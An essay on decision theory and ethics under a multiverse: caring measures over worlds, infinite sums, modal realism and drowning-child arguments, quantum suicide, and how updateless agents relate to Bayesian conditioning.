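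Suppose the program for the better world is 10²⁰ bits long because it contains whole brains. By itself, it gives that world a weight of 1/2 raised to the power 10²⁰, which is practically zero. But once the designers have written out many copies of it in the original universe, a much shorter program can generate the same world by simulating that universe, finding its most common text and running it. If the simulation takes 1,000 bits and the other steps take another 1,000, the better world now has a weight of at least 1/2²⁰⁰⁰, so the copies have made it matter far more.

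Someone who believes in reality fluid, and thinks the universal distribution describes it, has to accept that the people who build the obelisk and write the graffiti change how real things are. Matolcsi finds this very strange. If the weights instead measure how much he cares, he can refuse to care more about a civilisation because of its obelisk, or about a world because of graffiti. He expects the weights he finally settles on to include some kind of "no shenanigans" clause.

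This refusal makes the weights less precise. Suppose a civilisation builds an enormous telescope for scientific reasons and thereby becomes the easiest in its galaxy to describe. Matolcsi has no rule for whether its extra weight counts as a trick. He may also want to keep description length for other purposes, such as giving little weight to Boltzmann brains, so short descriptions would count in some cases and not in others. Two people who both reject tricks could therefore disagree about a case and be unable to settle it by calculation. Matolcsi replies that the mathematics never helped UDASSA's supporters agree on how much weight a particular moment gets.

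An updateless agent is supposed to have its weights from the start, but Matolcsi doesn't claim to know his. He treats his present intuitions as a rough guide to the values he would reach after long reflection. What he learns while reflecting may affect which values he reaches, so it is unclear which weights should determine his best policy.

### Many distributions with a cap on each

Matolcsi calls his framework Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). The agent has many distributions over worlds and moments, rather than one, and divides its total caring among them. The value attainable under each distribution is capped, so none can contribute more than its share.

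In his example, one distribution has a weight of 2% and covers every point in space and time, with a discount of 1% per billion years from the Big Bang. If people filled the whole universe with joy, they would achieve 2% of everything he cares about. Learning that space contains a hundred times as many stars as he had thought wouldn't raise this to 200%.

Suppose an act fills 0.003 of space with joy instead of 0.002 for a billion years, starting 13 billion years after the Big Bang. With this discount, that period has about 0.88% of the distribution's weight. The act therefore adds 0.02 × 0.0088 × 0.001, or about 0.00000018, to the agent's total. The agent does the same for every other distribution, adds up the results and picks the act with the highest sum.

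The cap prevents an unlikely story from dominating just because it includes an infinite reward. Matolcsi estimates that about 1/10,000 of his influence on what he cares about comes from worlds where an existing religion is true. Those worlds can't count for more than that, even if heaven is infinitely good in them.

If the distributions are fixed, OSAC is the updateless formula with a blended prior. A moment that has 1% of a distribution weighted 0.02 and 3% of a distribution weighted 0.05 counts for 0.0002 + 0.0015 = 0.0017, and an agent could have used that weight from the start. But some of Matolcsi's distributions are not fixed, because they cover only living beings. Filling empty planets with people whose lives are mediocre would shrink the share of such a distribution that goes to beings suffering elsewhere, without making any of them better off. Matolcsi calls this the weirdest conclusion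 of OSAC and the one he is least comfortable with, but he tentatively accepts it. It is hard to see why he should accept this and refuse the obelisk, since both improve the score by changing how much other lives count.

### What an orderly world changes

Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of his caring to distributions based on mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to what he calls mystical distributions, which favour worlds that are dramatic, good, terrible or beautiful. He thinks people who start from simplicity alone are cheating, because they find it appealing only after seeing how well simple laws explain the world. He asks them to imagine a voice from a burning bush announcing that this is the most just of all worlds and is full of spirits and miracles. He then asks whether they would walk away because they had already decided to care only about simple worlds. This is a weaker objection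 than it seems, because the universal distribution gives some weight to any world that a program can generate, including worlds with miracles.

Despite his starting weights, Matolcsi concludes that he should act mostly for the sake of simple worlds. If he lived in the most dramatic possible world, he would expect to see something like dragons that defy gravity, but he sees objects falling according to a few simple laws. His choices after this observation directly affect the simple worlds he cares about. They affect the most dramatic world only through some odd connection, such as a deity there who creates orderly worlds and later rescues their inhabitants.

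He sees no reason why such a deity would prefer simple laws to, say, beauty. He gives simplicity 0.1% of his own caring, so he also gives 0.1% to the idea that simplicity is the way to influence dramatic worlds, and divides this by four because the story is contrived. The mystical distributions have 0.999 × 0.001 × 1/4, or about 0.00025, of his influence, compared with 0.001 for the simple ones, so they make up about 20% of the total. He lowers this to 10% because he seems to live at an especially important time if the world is what it looks like, and to 1% because nobody knows what a deity in a dramatic world would want. He devotes this 1% to becoming wiser and kinder, which includes calling his grandparents a bit more often.

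Matolcsi says all these numbers are "kind of made up". The 0.1% hardly matters if the same figure applies to his own love of simplicity and to the deity's, because it then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. When a reader asked why the two should be related, Matolcsi answered that both depend on how weird it is to value simple physics. But a deity might have other reasons to create orderly worlds, such as their being easier to run. If the figure for the deity were 10%, the mystical distributions would have about 0.025 of Matolcsi's influence against 0.001, or 96% of the total, and he would have to act mainly for their sake.

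He also worries that he could keep adjusting the weights until they gave the answer he wanted. One of his own examples shows how easy this is. Two equally plausible theories each predict a million worlds. On theory A all of them can support life, and on theory B only one can. If an agent cares equally about every inhabited world, theory B gets a millionth of the weight, and Matolcsi objects that even strong evidence could then hardly persuade people that habitable worlds are rare. He therefore uses three distributions: one over all the inhabited worlds, one over those of theory A and one over those of theory B, with weights in the ratio 10 : 1 : 1. Almost all of theory B's weight comes from the last distribution, so its share is 1/12, or 8.3%, which he says "sounds about right". A ratio of 3 : 1 : 1 would give 20%, and 100 : 1 : 1 would give about 1%.

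### Whether influence is evidence under another name

An agent seems to have updated if it cared mostly about dramatic worlds but, after looking around, acted for the sake of simple ones. A reader asked Matolcsi what kind of update this was, if he doesn't believe in probabilities. He answered with the policy of getting a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons and not getting one otherwise. This policy serves both the worlds with dragons and the worlds without them. An agent that sees no dragons and buys no sword is following one branch of the policy, and none of its weights have changed.

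Suppose a dragon world has a weight of 0.9 and an orderly world has a weight of 0.1. One in 1,000 inhabitants of the dragon world never sees a dragon, and no one in the orderly world ever sees one. The instruction for people who have seen no dragons affects 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 of what the agent cares about in the dragon world and 0.1 in the orderly world, so the orderly world has 99.1% of the influence on that instruction. An agent that conditioned on seeing no dragons, and reasoned as if it were a randomly chosen inhabitant, would do the same calculation and be 99.1% confident of living in the orderly world.

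So accounting for influence gives the same arithmetic as updating here, but the two differ in other cases. The dragon world keeps its weight of 0.9, and would matter again if something in it depended on what people do when they see no dragons, as Omega's payment depends on what the player does after tails. Influence also depends on things that are not evidence. Matolcsi cut the mystical share from 10% to 1% because he didn't know how to help those worlds, but not knowing what a deity wants is no reason to think it less likely to exist.

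The 0.1% he assigned to the deity is harder to interpret as a measure of caring. He chose to care about the most dramatic world, whichever that is, but he didn't choose whether it contains a deity who rescues people from orderly worlds, and the 0.1% is his credence that it does. Even an agent that chooses its weights freely needs credences about what the worlds it cares about contain.

### Adding everything up without weights

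The proposal in *PSA* to add everything up without a measure comes from Elias Schmied. He relies on Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which uses the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinitely large and infinitely small ones.

Ord represents an infinite sum by the sequence of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + … the totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and he calls this infinite number ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … is ω − 1. So if one more person benefits and nobody loses, the total is larger, even if infinitely many people were already benefiting.

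However, alternating the gains and losses of the copies who carry umbrellas gives running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. To assign these totals a single number, the theory needs an ultrafilter, a rule that specifies which sets of positions in a sequence count as decisive. Every ultrafilter makes either the odd positions decisive, so the sum is 1, or the even ones, so it is 0. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) mentions that the choice is underdetermined. Ord's solution is to accept a claim only if it is true for every ultrafilter.

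The sum still depends on the order in which we add the terms. If we add two gains for every loss, it is about ω/3 on every ultrafilter, and if we add two losses for every gain, it is about −ω/3. The same copies with the same benefits therefore make carrying the umbrella infinitely good in one order and infinitely bad in the other.

Even inserting zeros can change an infinite sum. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so summing over the prizes gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω. But Ord prefers to sum over every whole number in order, including those that are never prizes, which gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + …. After a million terms, the first sum is 1,000,000 and the second is only 19. Ord therefore values the gamble at about the base-2 logarithm of ω, which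 is infinite but far smaller than ω.

Some of this is unavoidable. Putting a zero in front of 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, …, the same sequence as subtracting 1 from every term. Any theory on which the total gets worse when everyone is made worse off must rank the second sequence below the first. Lauwers showed in 1998 that no such theory can also ignore infinite rearrangements.

Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, thinks this drawback is reasonable to accept. Mathematicians usually count two infinite sets as equally large if they can pair off the members, and rearranging a sequence pairs it with itself. Someone who rejects pairing as a measure of size shouldn't expect a rearranged sequence to keep its total. A reader objected that the approach implies we could improve things by making everyone worse off and moving people around. For example, if people with a utility of 1 alternate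 with people at 0, the total is about 0.5ω. If everyone then loses 0.1 and moves so that two of every three come from the first group, the total rises to about 0.57ω. Weights have a similar defect, since moving people to places with more weight can also make up for a loss to everyone.

Schmied's defence explains why order matters, but not which order to use. Moments in time have an order, but Ord's method for space needs a privileged starting point, which our universe is not thought to have. Ord writes that he can't see how to apply the method to an infinite set of people in no particular order. Possible worlds have no particular order either, because none comes before another or lies nearer to some centre.

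One possible order comes from programs. A reader of *PSA* pointed out that if we treat all programs of a given length as equally likely and let the length grow without limit, we get back the universal distribution, because, as with Dai's tapes, a short program leaves more bits free to vary. Schmied replied that grouping programs by length already brings in something like a preference for simplicity. Another reader suggested picking the instructions of an infinitely long program at random. This avoids any limit on length, but it also starts from a measure, since it assumes a probability for each instruction.

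Without some preference for simplicity, the proposal also has trouble with Boltzmann brains, which would dominate a plain sum if heat death lasts forever. Schmied lists this as a serious issue, though he thinks it is less bad than it first seems.

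## Whether choices matter when every outcome happens

All these ways of adding up value, with weights or without, assume that an act can change the total. If everything possible happens somewhere, this isn't obvious. Somebody pulls a drowning child out of a lake, and in another world somebody very like them walks past. Had the rescuer walked past too, there would still be worlds with a rescue and worlds without one. *Caring about possible people in far Worlds*, a LessWrong post, sets out a worry of this kind in numbered premises. In full, the argument is:

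1. Every possible outcome occurs in some world.
2. No act changes which outcomes are possible.
3. So no act changes which outcomes occur.
4. An act makes a difference only if it changes which outcomes occur.
5. So no act makes a difference.

### Adams, Lewis and Heller

Philosophers discussed this argument long before LessWrong did. David Lewis held that every possible world exists as fully as ours, a view known as modal realism. He thought "actual" works like "here", in that each speaker uses it for the world they are in, and no world is actual in any deeper sense. Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, asked what would then be wrong with bringing about an evil, since it will occur in some other world anyway. He doubted that Lewis's account could give an ethically satisfying answer. Adams thought people condemn deliberate evil so strongly partly because they believe the actual world has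 a special status beyond being ours. He notes that a fictional character's sorrows may move us, but we don't really believe it is bad that evils occur in a world that isn't actual.

That remark also counts against the caring reading if the other worlds don't exist. Garrabrant's speaker kept hoping that the creatures would survive in a simulation nobody was running, but on Adams's view, nothing bad happens if they die.

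Adams argued that predictions would become pointless too. Someone who writes that humans will land on Mars by 2100 exists, up to that moment, in the same way in worlds where this comes true and in worlds where it doesn't, so the writer has no reason to assert it rather than its opposite. Weighting the worlds would give the writer a reason to assert whatever is true in the worlds with more weight. Lewis can avoid the problem without weights because he holds that each person exists in only one world. In his view, other worlds contain only our counterparts, who are separate people sufficiently similar to us.

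Lewis answered Adams in the section "A Road to Indifference?" of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). According to Cresswell's *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005), Lewis thought it futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, because it couldn't have been. He thought people instead want to have certain properties themselves. For example, Cresswell describes a person who hopes to win a lottery, knowing that someone else will win if they don't. Lewis wrote that evils in other worlds "aren't your evils". *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes him as saying that an ethics of our own world is "quite universalistic enough", and probably too universalistic, because it betrays our affection for particular people.

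Cresswell finds this a strange thing to say about morality. It reminds him of people who respond to poverty in distant countries by saying that we are responsible for our own.

An updateless agent can't use Lewis's answer, because an agent that cared only about its worldmates, the people who share its world, would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. An updateless agent also can't tell, when it fixes its weights, which people will be its worldmates.

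In 2003, Mark Heller turned the argument into a refutation of modal realism. He imagines that Roz, on Earth, can easily save a drowning child called Righty, while Lisa, on a distant planet, can save a child called Lefty. The two women are in identical brain and mental states. Each woman's choice first appears as the spin of an electron in her brain, up for a rescue and down for walking away. The laws of nature always give the two electrons opposite spins, so exactly one child will live. Heller thinks Roz may then have no clear obligation to save Righty, and that modal realism puts everyone in her position. Since people obviously have to save drowning children, he concludes that modal realism is false.

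It is debatable whether a moral judgement can refute a theory about what exists. The philosopher Alex Barber observes that even moral realists, who believe in moral facts, don't treat a scientific theory's moral implications as evidence for or against it, and asks whether philosophy is also immune to moral refutation. *Caring about possible people in far Worlds* follows Heller's reasoning and treats many worlds as less likely as a result. A reader replied that a person's preferences have no bearing on what the multiverse is like.

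Cresswell thinks Heller has mistaken other possible worlds for remote parts of this one. In Lewis's theory, "my counterpart saves the child" means only that I could have saved the child. Anyone who walks past deserves blame because they could have saved the child, since nobody deserves blame for failing to do the impossible. Roz ought to save Righty if some world open to her in which she does so is better than any in which she doesn't, and that comparison doesn't depend on what possible worlds are.

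This reply works only if talk of worlds is a way of talking about possibility. Cresswell concedes that if modal realism were a claim about what the actual universe contains, it would have the moral consequences its critics describe. Many-worlds quantum mechanics is such a claim, and the mathematical multiverse comes close to being one, so people who believe in either still need an answer to the critics.

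### Changing the weight of good outcomes

One answer is that more matters than which outcomes happen. Suppose a rescuer gives a total weight of 0.1 to worlds where someone in her position finds a child drowning. In worlds that make up 0.08 of that 0.1, this person reasons exactly as she does. In the remaining 0.02, the person reasons differently and saves the child in half of the worlds by weight.

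| Person at the lake | Weight | If her reasoning leads to saving | If her reasoning leads to walking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons as she does | 0.08 | Child lives | Child drowns |
| Reasons differently, saves | 0.01 | Child lives | Child lives |
| Reasons differently, walks on | 0.01 | Child drowns | Child drowns |
| Total weight of rescues | | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Rescues and drownings both occur whether or not a passerby saves a drowning child, but rescues have a weight of 0.09 if she saves the child and 0.01 if she doesn't. If a saved life is worth 1, saving the child is worth 0.08 more than walking on.

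Weights alone can't produce this difference. If each world is a complete history with a fixed weight, the total weight of the worlds that contain a rescue is also fixed, so no choice can increase it. The table depends on Dai's representation of worlds as programs that call the agent as a subroutine. The subroutine's answer affects what happens when a program runs, but not the program's weight.

Updateless decision theory treats a decision as the output of a computation, and the same computation with the same input gives the same output in every world, just as 7 × 8 is always 56. If a rescuer's reasoning leads her to save a child, the same reasoning in the same situation never leads to walking on. Some of her counterparts do walk on, but they reason differently or see something different. She therefore can't excuse walking on by supposing that an exact copy of her will save the child.

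A causal decision theorist would ignore the copies, because the rescuer causes nothing in their worlds. The theorist could answer the indifference argument by saying that the rescuer's act saves one more child whatever her copies do. An updateless agent instead evaluates the act in every world where its reasoning runs.

It is harder to say what the "walking on" column describes. If her reasoning in fact leads to a rescue, the same reasoning cannot lead to walking on. She can still deliberate, because she doesn't know her answer until she reaches it. But a contradiction implies anything, so she needs a rule for which facts change with her answer and which stay fixed. The table is built on an assumed rule. Someone whose reasoning differs from hers in one trivial step could reasonably belong in the top row or in one of the others.

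*Caring about possible people in far Worlds* raises a different objection to reality fluid. An act can change the share of a world's successors that turn out well, say from 5% to 25%, but the author thinks that what matters morally is the absolute quantity of good, which no act changes. A commenter compared reality fluid to weight, which people also state relative to a unit, such as the kilogram. Not knowing how to convert between units would be a practical problem, the commenter said, but not a philosophical one. The author answered that two unrelated worlds have no conversion rate unless someone adds one.

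An agent with prior weights already has a measure that makes its choices matter, even if every outcome happens. In a world with a prior weight of 0.6, raising the share of good branches from 5% to 25% raises their weight in the total from 0.03 to 0.15. The objection to adding a measure keeps some force if the weights represent reality fluid, because the 0.6 is then a fact that nobody can observe, but not if they represent how much the agent cares about each world.

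### When the decision itself branches

The rescuer's exact copies act alike only if their reasoning determines what they do. Suppose she lets a quantum coin with two equal branches decide. The worlds with a total weight of 0.08 then each contain a branch where she saves the child and a branch where she walks on. Rescues have a weight of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, halfway between 0.09 if she always saves the child and 0.01 if she never does. If she saves the child in a fraction p of the branches by weight, rescues have a weight of 0.08p + 0.01.

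Both results of the coin toss happen, but she still chooses whether to toss. The value of tossing is an average of the values of the two policies that don't use the coin, so tossing can't beat the better one as long as total value is a weighted sum and nobody is trying to predict her.

Her brain may also branch without her choosing it. If she intends to save the child, but chance events in her neurons make successors with 1% of the branch weight walk on, rescues have a weight of 0.99 × 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.0892. If she intends to walk on, with the same 1% chance of a slip, rescues have a weight of only 0.0108.

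Heller's electrons remove even this control. If Roz and Lisa are in two separate worlds with a weight of 0.04 each, in place of the 0.08, rescues have a weight of 0.05 whichever woman saves a child, because one electron is always up. The reasoning that the women share can't raise that weight. An agent that cares about worlds in proportion to their weights should therefore agree with Heller that the women can't change the total. But this is because he stipulates that the electrons decide who lives. Someone whose reasoning can change the weight of a rescue isn't in Roz's position, even if every world exists.

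### Quantum suicide

An agent has no successor to care about in a branch where it dies. *Refuting Strong AI* (2019) recounts a thought experiment that Tegmark described in 1998, in which an experimenter stands in front of a gun that fires or stays silent depending on a quantum measurement. On the many-worlds view, the experimenter is then alive in one branch and dead in another. However often they repeat the experiment, some branch contains a living experimenter.

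Quantum immortality is the related claim that nobody can ever experience their own death. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) quotes a biography of Everett that says he firmly believed his theory guaranteed him immortality. The paper adds that most modern discussions reject the idea, even those by people who accept many worlds.

Whether many worlds gives someone a reason to risk death depends on how they treat the branches where they are dead. Suppose someone is offered a gamble with two equally weighted branches: they win a prize in one and die in the other. They value their current life at 100, life with the prize at 110, and being dead at 0. An agent that cares only about the branches where it survives, and rescales their weights to sum to 1, values the gamble at 1 × 110 = 110 and accepts. An agent whose weights stay fixed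 values it at 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 0 = 55 and refuses.

Rescaling after ordinary evidence is harmless because the divisor is the same for every act. Here the divisor is 0.5 if the agent accepts and 1 if it refuses, so the agent can raise its score by eliminating the branches in which it would have had an ordinary life. The same mistake is possible without many worlds, since someone in a single world who ignored every outcome in which they died would accept the same gamble on an ordinary coin.

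The rescaled total also leaves out everyone else in the branches where the agent dies, including the family and friends who go on living without it. After ten rounds, those branches hold all but 1/1,024 of the weight. An agent that cares about these people at all has to keep those branches in the sum.

The experimenter can also survive with an injury. *Refuting Strong AI* imagines that the experimenter sneezes during the 58th event, so that a bullet would cause pain instead of death. Suppose one shot in a hundred injures the experimenter without killing them, and the experiment stops after an injury. After ten rounds, the branches with an unharmed experimenter have a weight of about 0.001, and those with an injured one about 0.01. Even an agent that rescales the weights of the surviving branches should assign about 91% probability to being injured.

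Jacques Mallah bases his objection on the amount of conscious life. In *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009), "measure" means an amount of consciousness, analogous to a number of minds. The effective probability of an outcome is the measure of seeing that outcome divided by the total measure. Suppose 1,000 minds take the gamble and 500 die. All the remaining minds see a win, so the effective probability of seeing a win is 500/500 = 1. But this ratio doesn't reflect the fall in the total from 1,000 to 500. To account for time, Mallah multiplies the number of minds by the subjective time they are conscious. If each mind that died would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the gamble eliminates 20,000 years of experience.

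Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, argues that choices shouldn't be based on probabilities alone. Reducing the measure of consciousness has the same effect as reducing the number of people, and people generally consider more conscious life desirable. He attributes the "quantum immortality" fallacy to ignoring this. Like Greaves, he thinks that branch weights guide choices through preferences and not through uncertainty about the future. Greaves accepts caring by weight as basic, but Mallah justifies it on the grounds that a branch with more consciousness in effect contains more people, and the good of the many outweighs the good of the few.

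That reason holds only if the amount of consciousness differs between branches and matches their weights. Mallah acknowledges that the amount depends on one's theory of consciousness, and he doesn't think decision theory can show that it matches the weights. He cites a toy alternative from the philosopher David Albert, who multiplies the squared amplitude by the observer's mass. The agent with fixed weights can refuse the gamble without settling how much consciousness each branch contains, because it values the life it would have had in the branches where it dies.

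Neither argument would persuade someone who only wants at least one of their future selves to exist and do well. This preference is consistent, but a similar preference about other people would imply that killing half a town is harmless if the other half prospers.

Tegmark also claimed that repeated survival would convince the experimenter that many worlds is true, but would convince nobody else, because the assistant sees the experimenter die in almost all branches. *Refuting Strong AI* rejects this claim, which depends on whether the experimenter rescales the weight of the surviving branches. Suppose the experimenter gives a prior weight of 0.5 to many worlds and 0.5 to a rival theory on which each measurement has a single random result. After ten rounds, the survivor has 1/1,024 of the branch weight on many worlds, and a 1/1,024 chance of existing on the rival theory. With fixed weights,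 both theories get 0.5/1,024, so survival favours neither. If the experimenter rescales the surviving branches to 1, many worlds gets 0.5 against 0.5/1,024 for its rival, and the experimenter becomes about 99.9% sure of many worlds.

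## Updating as ceasing to care about excluded worlds

Rescaling the weights of the surviving branches changes what the quantum gambler chooses. Conditioning on ordinary evidence rescales the weights of the surviving worlds in the same way, yet an agent that conditions usually makes the same choices as one with a fixed caring measure. The reason, and the cases where their choices differ, can be found with a little algebra.

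### How the sum splits

An updateless agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of Σ_w μ(w) · U(w, π). Let o(w) be the observation the agent makes in world w, and let π(o) be the act that the policy prescribes after observation o. Assume that

- the agent makes the same observation in w whatever policy it follows;
- the value of w depends only on the act the agent performs there, so U(w, π) = u(w, π(o(w))) for some function u.

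The first assumption sorts the worlds into groups, one for each observation, and the groups are the same for every policy. Adding up the total group by group gives

Σ_w μ(w) · U(w, π) = Σ_o Σ_{w: o(w) = o} μ(w) · u(w, π(o))

Each inner sum depends only on the act that the policy prescribes for its observation. The agent can therefore maximise the total by choosing, for each observation, the act a that gives the highest sum of μ(w) · u(w, a) over the worlds in that group.

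An agent that conditions does the same calculation, then divides the inner sum by μ(o), the total weight of the group. This gives the expected utility of each act conditional on o. As with the witness's report about the coin, the division doesn't change which act is best.

The urn example had several observations in each world, but the split still worked because each world's score was a sum of parts, each depending on one announcement. If an early act affects how much a later one is worth, the agent has to work out the later acts first and reason backwards. Conditioning still finds the best policy in that case, as long as no act affects what happens in worlds where the agent never performs it.

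### Clouds and an umbrella

Suppose an agent looks at the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella. It gives weight 0.3 to cloudy worlds with rain, 0.2 to cloudy worlds without rain, 0.05 to clear worlds with rain, and 0.45 to clear worlds without rain. Carrying the umbrella lowers its utility by 2, and getting wet lowers it by 10.

In the cloudy worlds, taking the umbrella contributes (0.3 + 0.2) × −2 = −1 to the total, and leaving it at home contributes 0.3 × −10 = −3. In the clear worlds, taking it contributes −1 and leaving it contributes 0.05 × −10 = −0.5.

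| Policy | Cloudy worlds | Clear worlds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Take it only under clouds | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Take it only under a clear sky | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Never take it | −3 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella only under clouds. An agent that conditions on seeing clouds raises the weight of rain to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. It takes the umbrella, because the value of taking it is −2 and the value of leaving it is −6. Under a clear sky, the weight of rain is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The value of taking the umbrella is still −2, but the value of leaving it is −1, so the agent leaves it. These figures are all twice those in the table, because each group of worlds has a total weight of 0.5, but the choices are the same.

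On the caring reading, an agent that sees clouds still gives the clear worlds a total weight of 0.5. It leaves them out of the calculation only because its actions under clouds don't change them. Among the worlds its present choice affects, rainy ones get 0.6 of its caring, so it prepares for rain exactly as someone 60% confident of rain would.

The split also makes choosing much easier. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations before acting could have any of 1,024 records, so with two possible acts there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. When the sum splits, the agent can choose an act for the record it actually has instead of comparing all the policies.

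### Where the split fails

Counterfactual mugging violates the second assumption, because what the player receives in the heads worlds depends on what the policy prescribes after tails. A policy of paying loses $100 in the tails worlds and gains $10,000 in the heads worlds. The conditioning agent maximises over the tails worlds alone, so it ignores the larger gain and refuses to pay. Rescaling does not cause the refusal, since an agent that gave the heads worlds zero weight without rescaling would also refuse.

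The first assumption fails if a policy affects what the agent gets to observe. In a thought experiment from LessWrong, humanity either flourishes or dies out, and the agent can't influence which. If humanity flourishes, Omega gives the agent a button only if it predicts that the agent will press it. If humanity dies out, Omega gives the agent the button only if it predicts that the agent won't. Suppose the two fates have equal weight, Omega is right 99% of the time, flourishing is worth 1,000, extinction is worth 0, and pressing the button subtracts 1.

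Suppose an agent has the button and gives no weight to worlds where it doesn't. If its policy is to press, 99% of the remaining weight is on worlds where humanity flourishes, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 999 − 0.01 × 1 = 989. If its policy is not to press, only 1% is on such worlds, so not pressing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The agent therefore presses, as if the button could save humanity. With fixed weights, pressing is worth 499.5 and not pressing 500, because worlds where humanity flourishes have a total weight of 0.5 either way and pressing only adds a cost. The error comes from leaving out different worlds for each policy. In quantum suicide it came from the divisor, but here the divisor, the total weight of the worlds with a button, is 0.5 under both policies.

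Leaving out worlds also requires choosing a zero point for utility. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent would press a button, and the world is worth 10 with the agent in it and 15 without. An updateless agent compares 10 with 15 and has a policy of not pressing. An agent that ignores worlds where it doesn't exist effectively counts them as 0, so it compares 10 with 0 and presses. Subtracting 20 from every utility should make no difference, since it doesn't change how any two worlds compare. The updateless agent now compares −10 with −5 and still doesn't press, but the other agent compares −10 with 0 and no longer presses.

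Garrabrant relied on the split in 2014, when a reader questioned how evolution could have given him a simplicity-weighted concern for all worlds. The reader thought a mind adapted to its own surroundings would be more efficient. Garrabrant replied that caring about all worlds, weighted by simplicity, was no different from caring only about those that contain him, because his actions don't change the others. He would still hope that creatures in other worlds survive, but this hope would never affect his decisions.

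Whether he is right depends on what counts as a world containing him. In counterfactual mugging, if he counts any run of his decision procedure as himself, including the one inside Omega's prediction routine, then the heads world contains him and he pays under either description of his caring. If he counts only people who have made his present observations, the heads world doesn't contain him, and he refuses to pay if he cares only about worlds that do.

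Caring about all worlds and caring only about his own kind also lead to different decisions if Omega can predict him without running a copy of him. Suppose the coin was tossed a million years ago, and Omega would have made the sky green instead of blue if it had landed heads. Nobody like him ever lives in the green-sky world, but Omega works out by reasoning whether he would pay, and rewards the people there if he would. His choice then affects a world that doesn't contain him on any ordinary understanding.

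### Conditioning as a change of values

On the belief reading, an agent that gives the heads world zero weight after seeing tails has learnt that this world isn't the actual one. On the caring reading, the agent can't have learnt that, because this reading either holds that all the worlds exist or doesn't use the idea of existence. The agent has only stopped caring about what happens in the heads world, without learning anything new about how good life is there. In the umbrella example, this change of values has no consequences, since an agent who sees clouds can't affect the clear worlds anyway. In counterfactual mugging, it costs the agent in the heads world $10,000.

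Wei Dai described an agent that changes in this way in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), where he asked how an agent could be selfish at all. He considered three designs:

- an agent that values only its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal it receives;
- an agent with fixed values that include a detailed description of itself;
- an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

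The last design applies conditioning to people instead of worlds. Dai points out that it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, as does the agent that values only its perceptions. Neither agent is reflectively consistent, meaning that each would replace its own way of making decisions if it could. The agent with a built-in description of itself doesn't have this problem, but Dai thinks it can't be a model of human beings, because nobody is born with such a description. One reader replied that an agent could point to itself, just as a file position refers to data on whichever computer it is stored on.

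The discussion under Dai's post gives a simpler case in which this kind of selfishness is a disadvantage. A selfish person is about to be copied, and one of the copies will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the person wants that copy to choose the 2 units, since both copies are equally the person's future. After the copying, that copy cares only about itself and takes the 1 unit. So the person has a reason to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

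Dai isn't sure what such an agent should do about its values. An AI that judged its decision theory by its present values would freeze them, so that later observations no longer changed them. If it froze them after seeing tails, it would still refuse this request for $100, but it would pay in later games whose coins it hadn't yet seen. A human might instead decide that the earlier changes were mistakes and undo them. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish, because they would not yet have stopped caring about anyone. Dai also considers keeping the inconsistent way of choosing, because people may value not being too alien. He concludes only that selfishness may be as hard to understand as altruism.

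As a compromise, he suggested in March 2014 that an agent could care less about excluded worlds without ignoring them. Suppose the player in counterfactual mugging values a dollar in the excluded world at a fraction k of a dollar in their own. The $10,000 prize then justifies paying $100 if k is greater than 0.01. If the prize were only $101, k would have to be above about 0.99. An agent with k = 0.5 would pay when the prize is $10,000 but not when it is $101, whereas a fully updateless agent would pay in both cases.

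### Whether the change is a mistake

The standard argument for conditioning rests on dynamic consistency, which means that an agent's later choices match its plans. Refusing Omega violates this consistency. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, an economics paper by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, calls dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. The argument is that conditioning makes an agent dynamically consistent, and that an agent that replaces its weights after each observation can be dynamically consistent only if the new weights come from conditioning.

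The umbrella example shows why. Suppose carrying the umbrella reduces the agent's utility by c and getting wet reduces it by d. Before looking at the sky, the agent plans to take the umbrella under clouds if 0.5c is less than 0.3d, that is, if c/d is below 0.6. If it gives rain a weight of q after seeing clouds, it will take the umbrella if c/d is below q. The plan and the later choice agree for all values of c and d only if q is 0.6, the value that conditioning gives.

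Economists combine dynamic consistency with what they call consequentialism, the principle that an agent should ignore what would have happened if it had observed something else. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gives a set of axioms that yields both expected utility and Bayesian updating, and clarifies how the two relate to dynamic consistency. In ordinary situations, an agent that maximises expected utility can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism by conditioning. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that people who are sensitive to ambiguity, treating unknown odds differently from known ones, have to violate one of the two principles.

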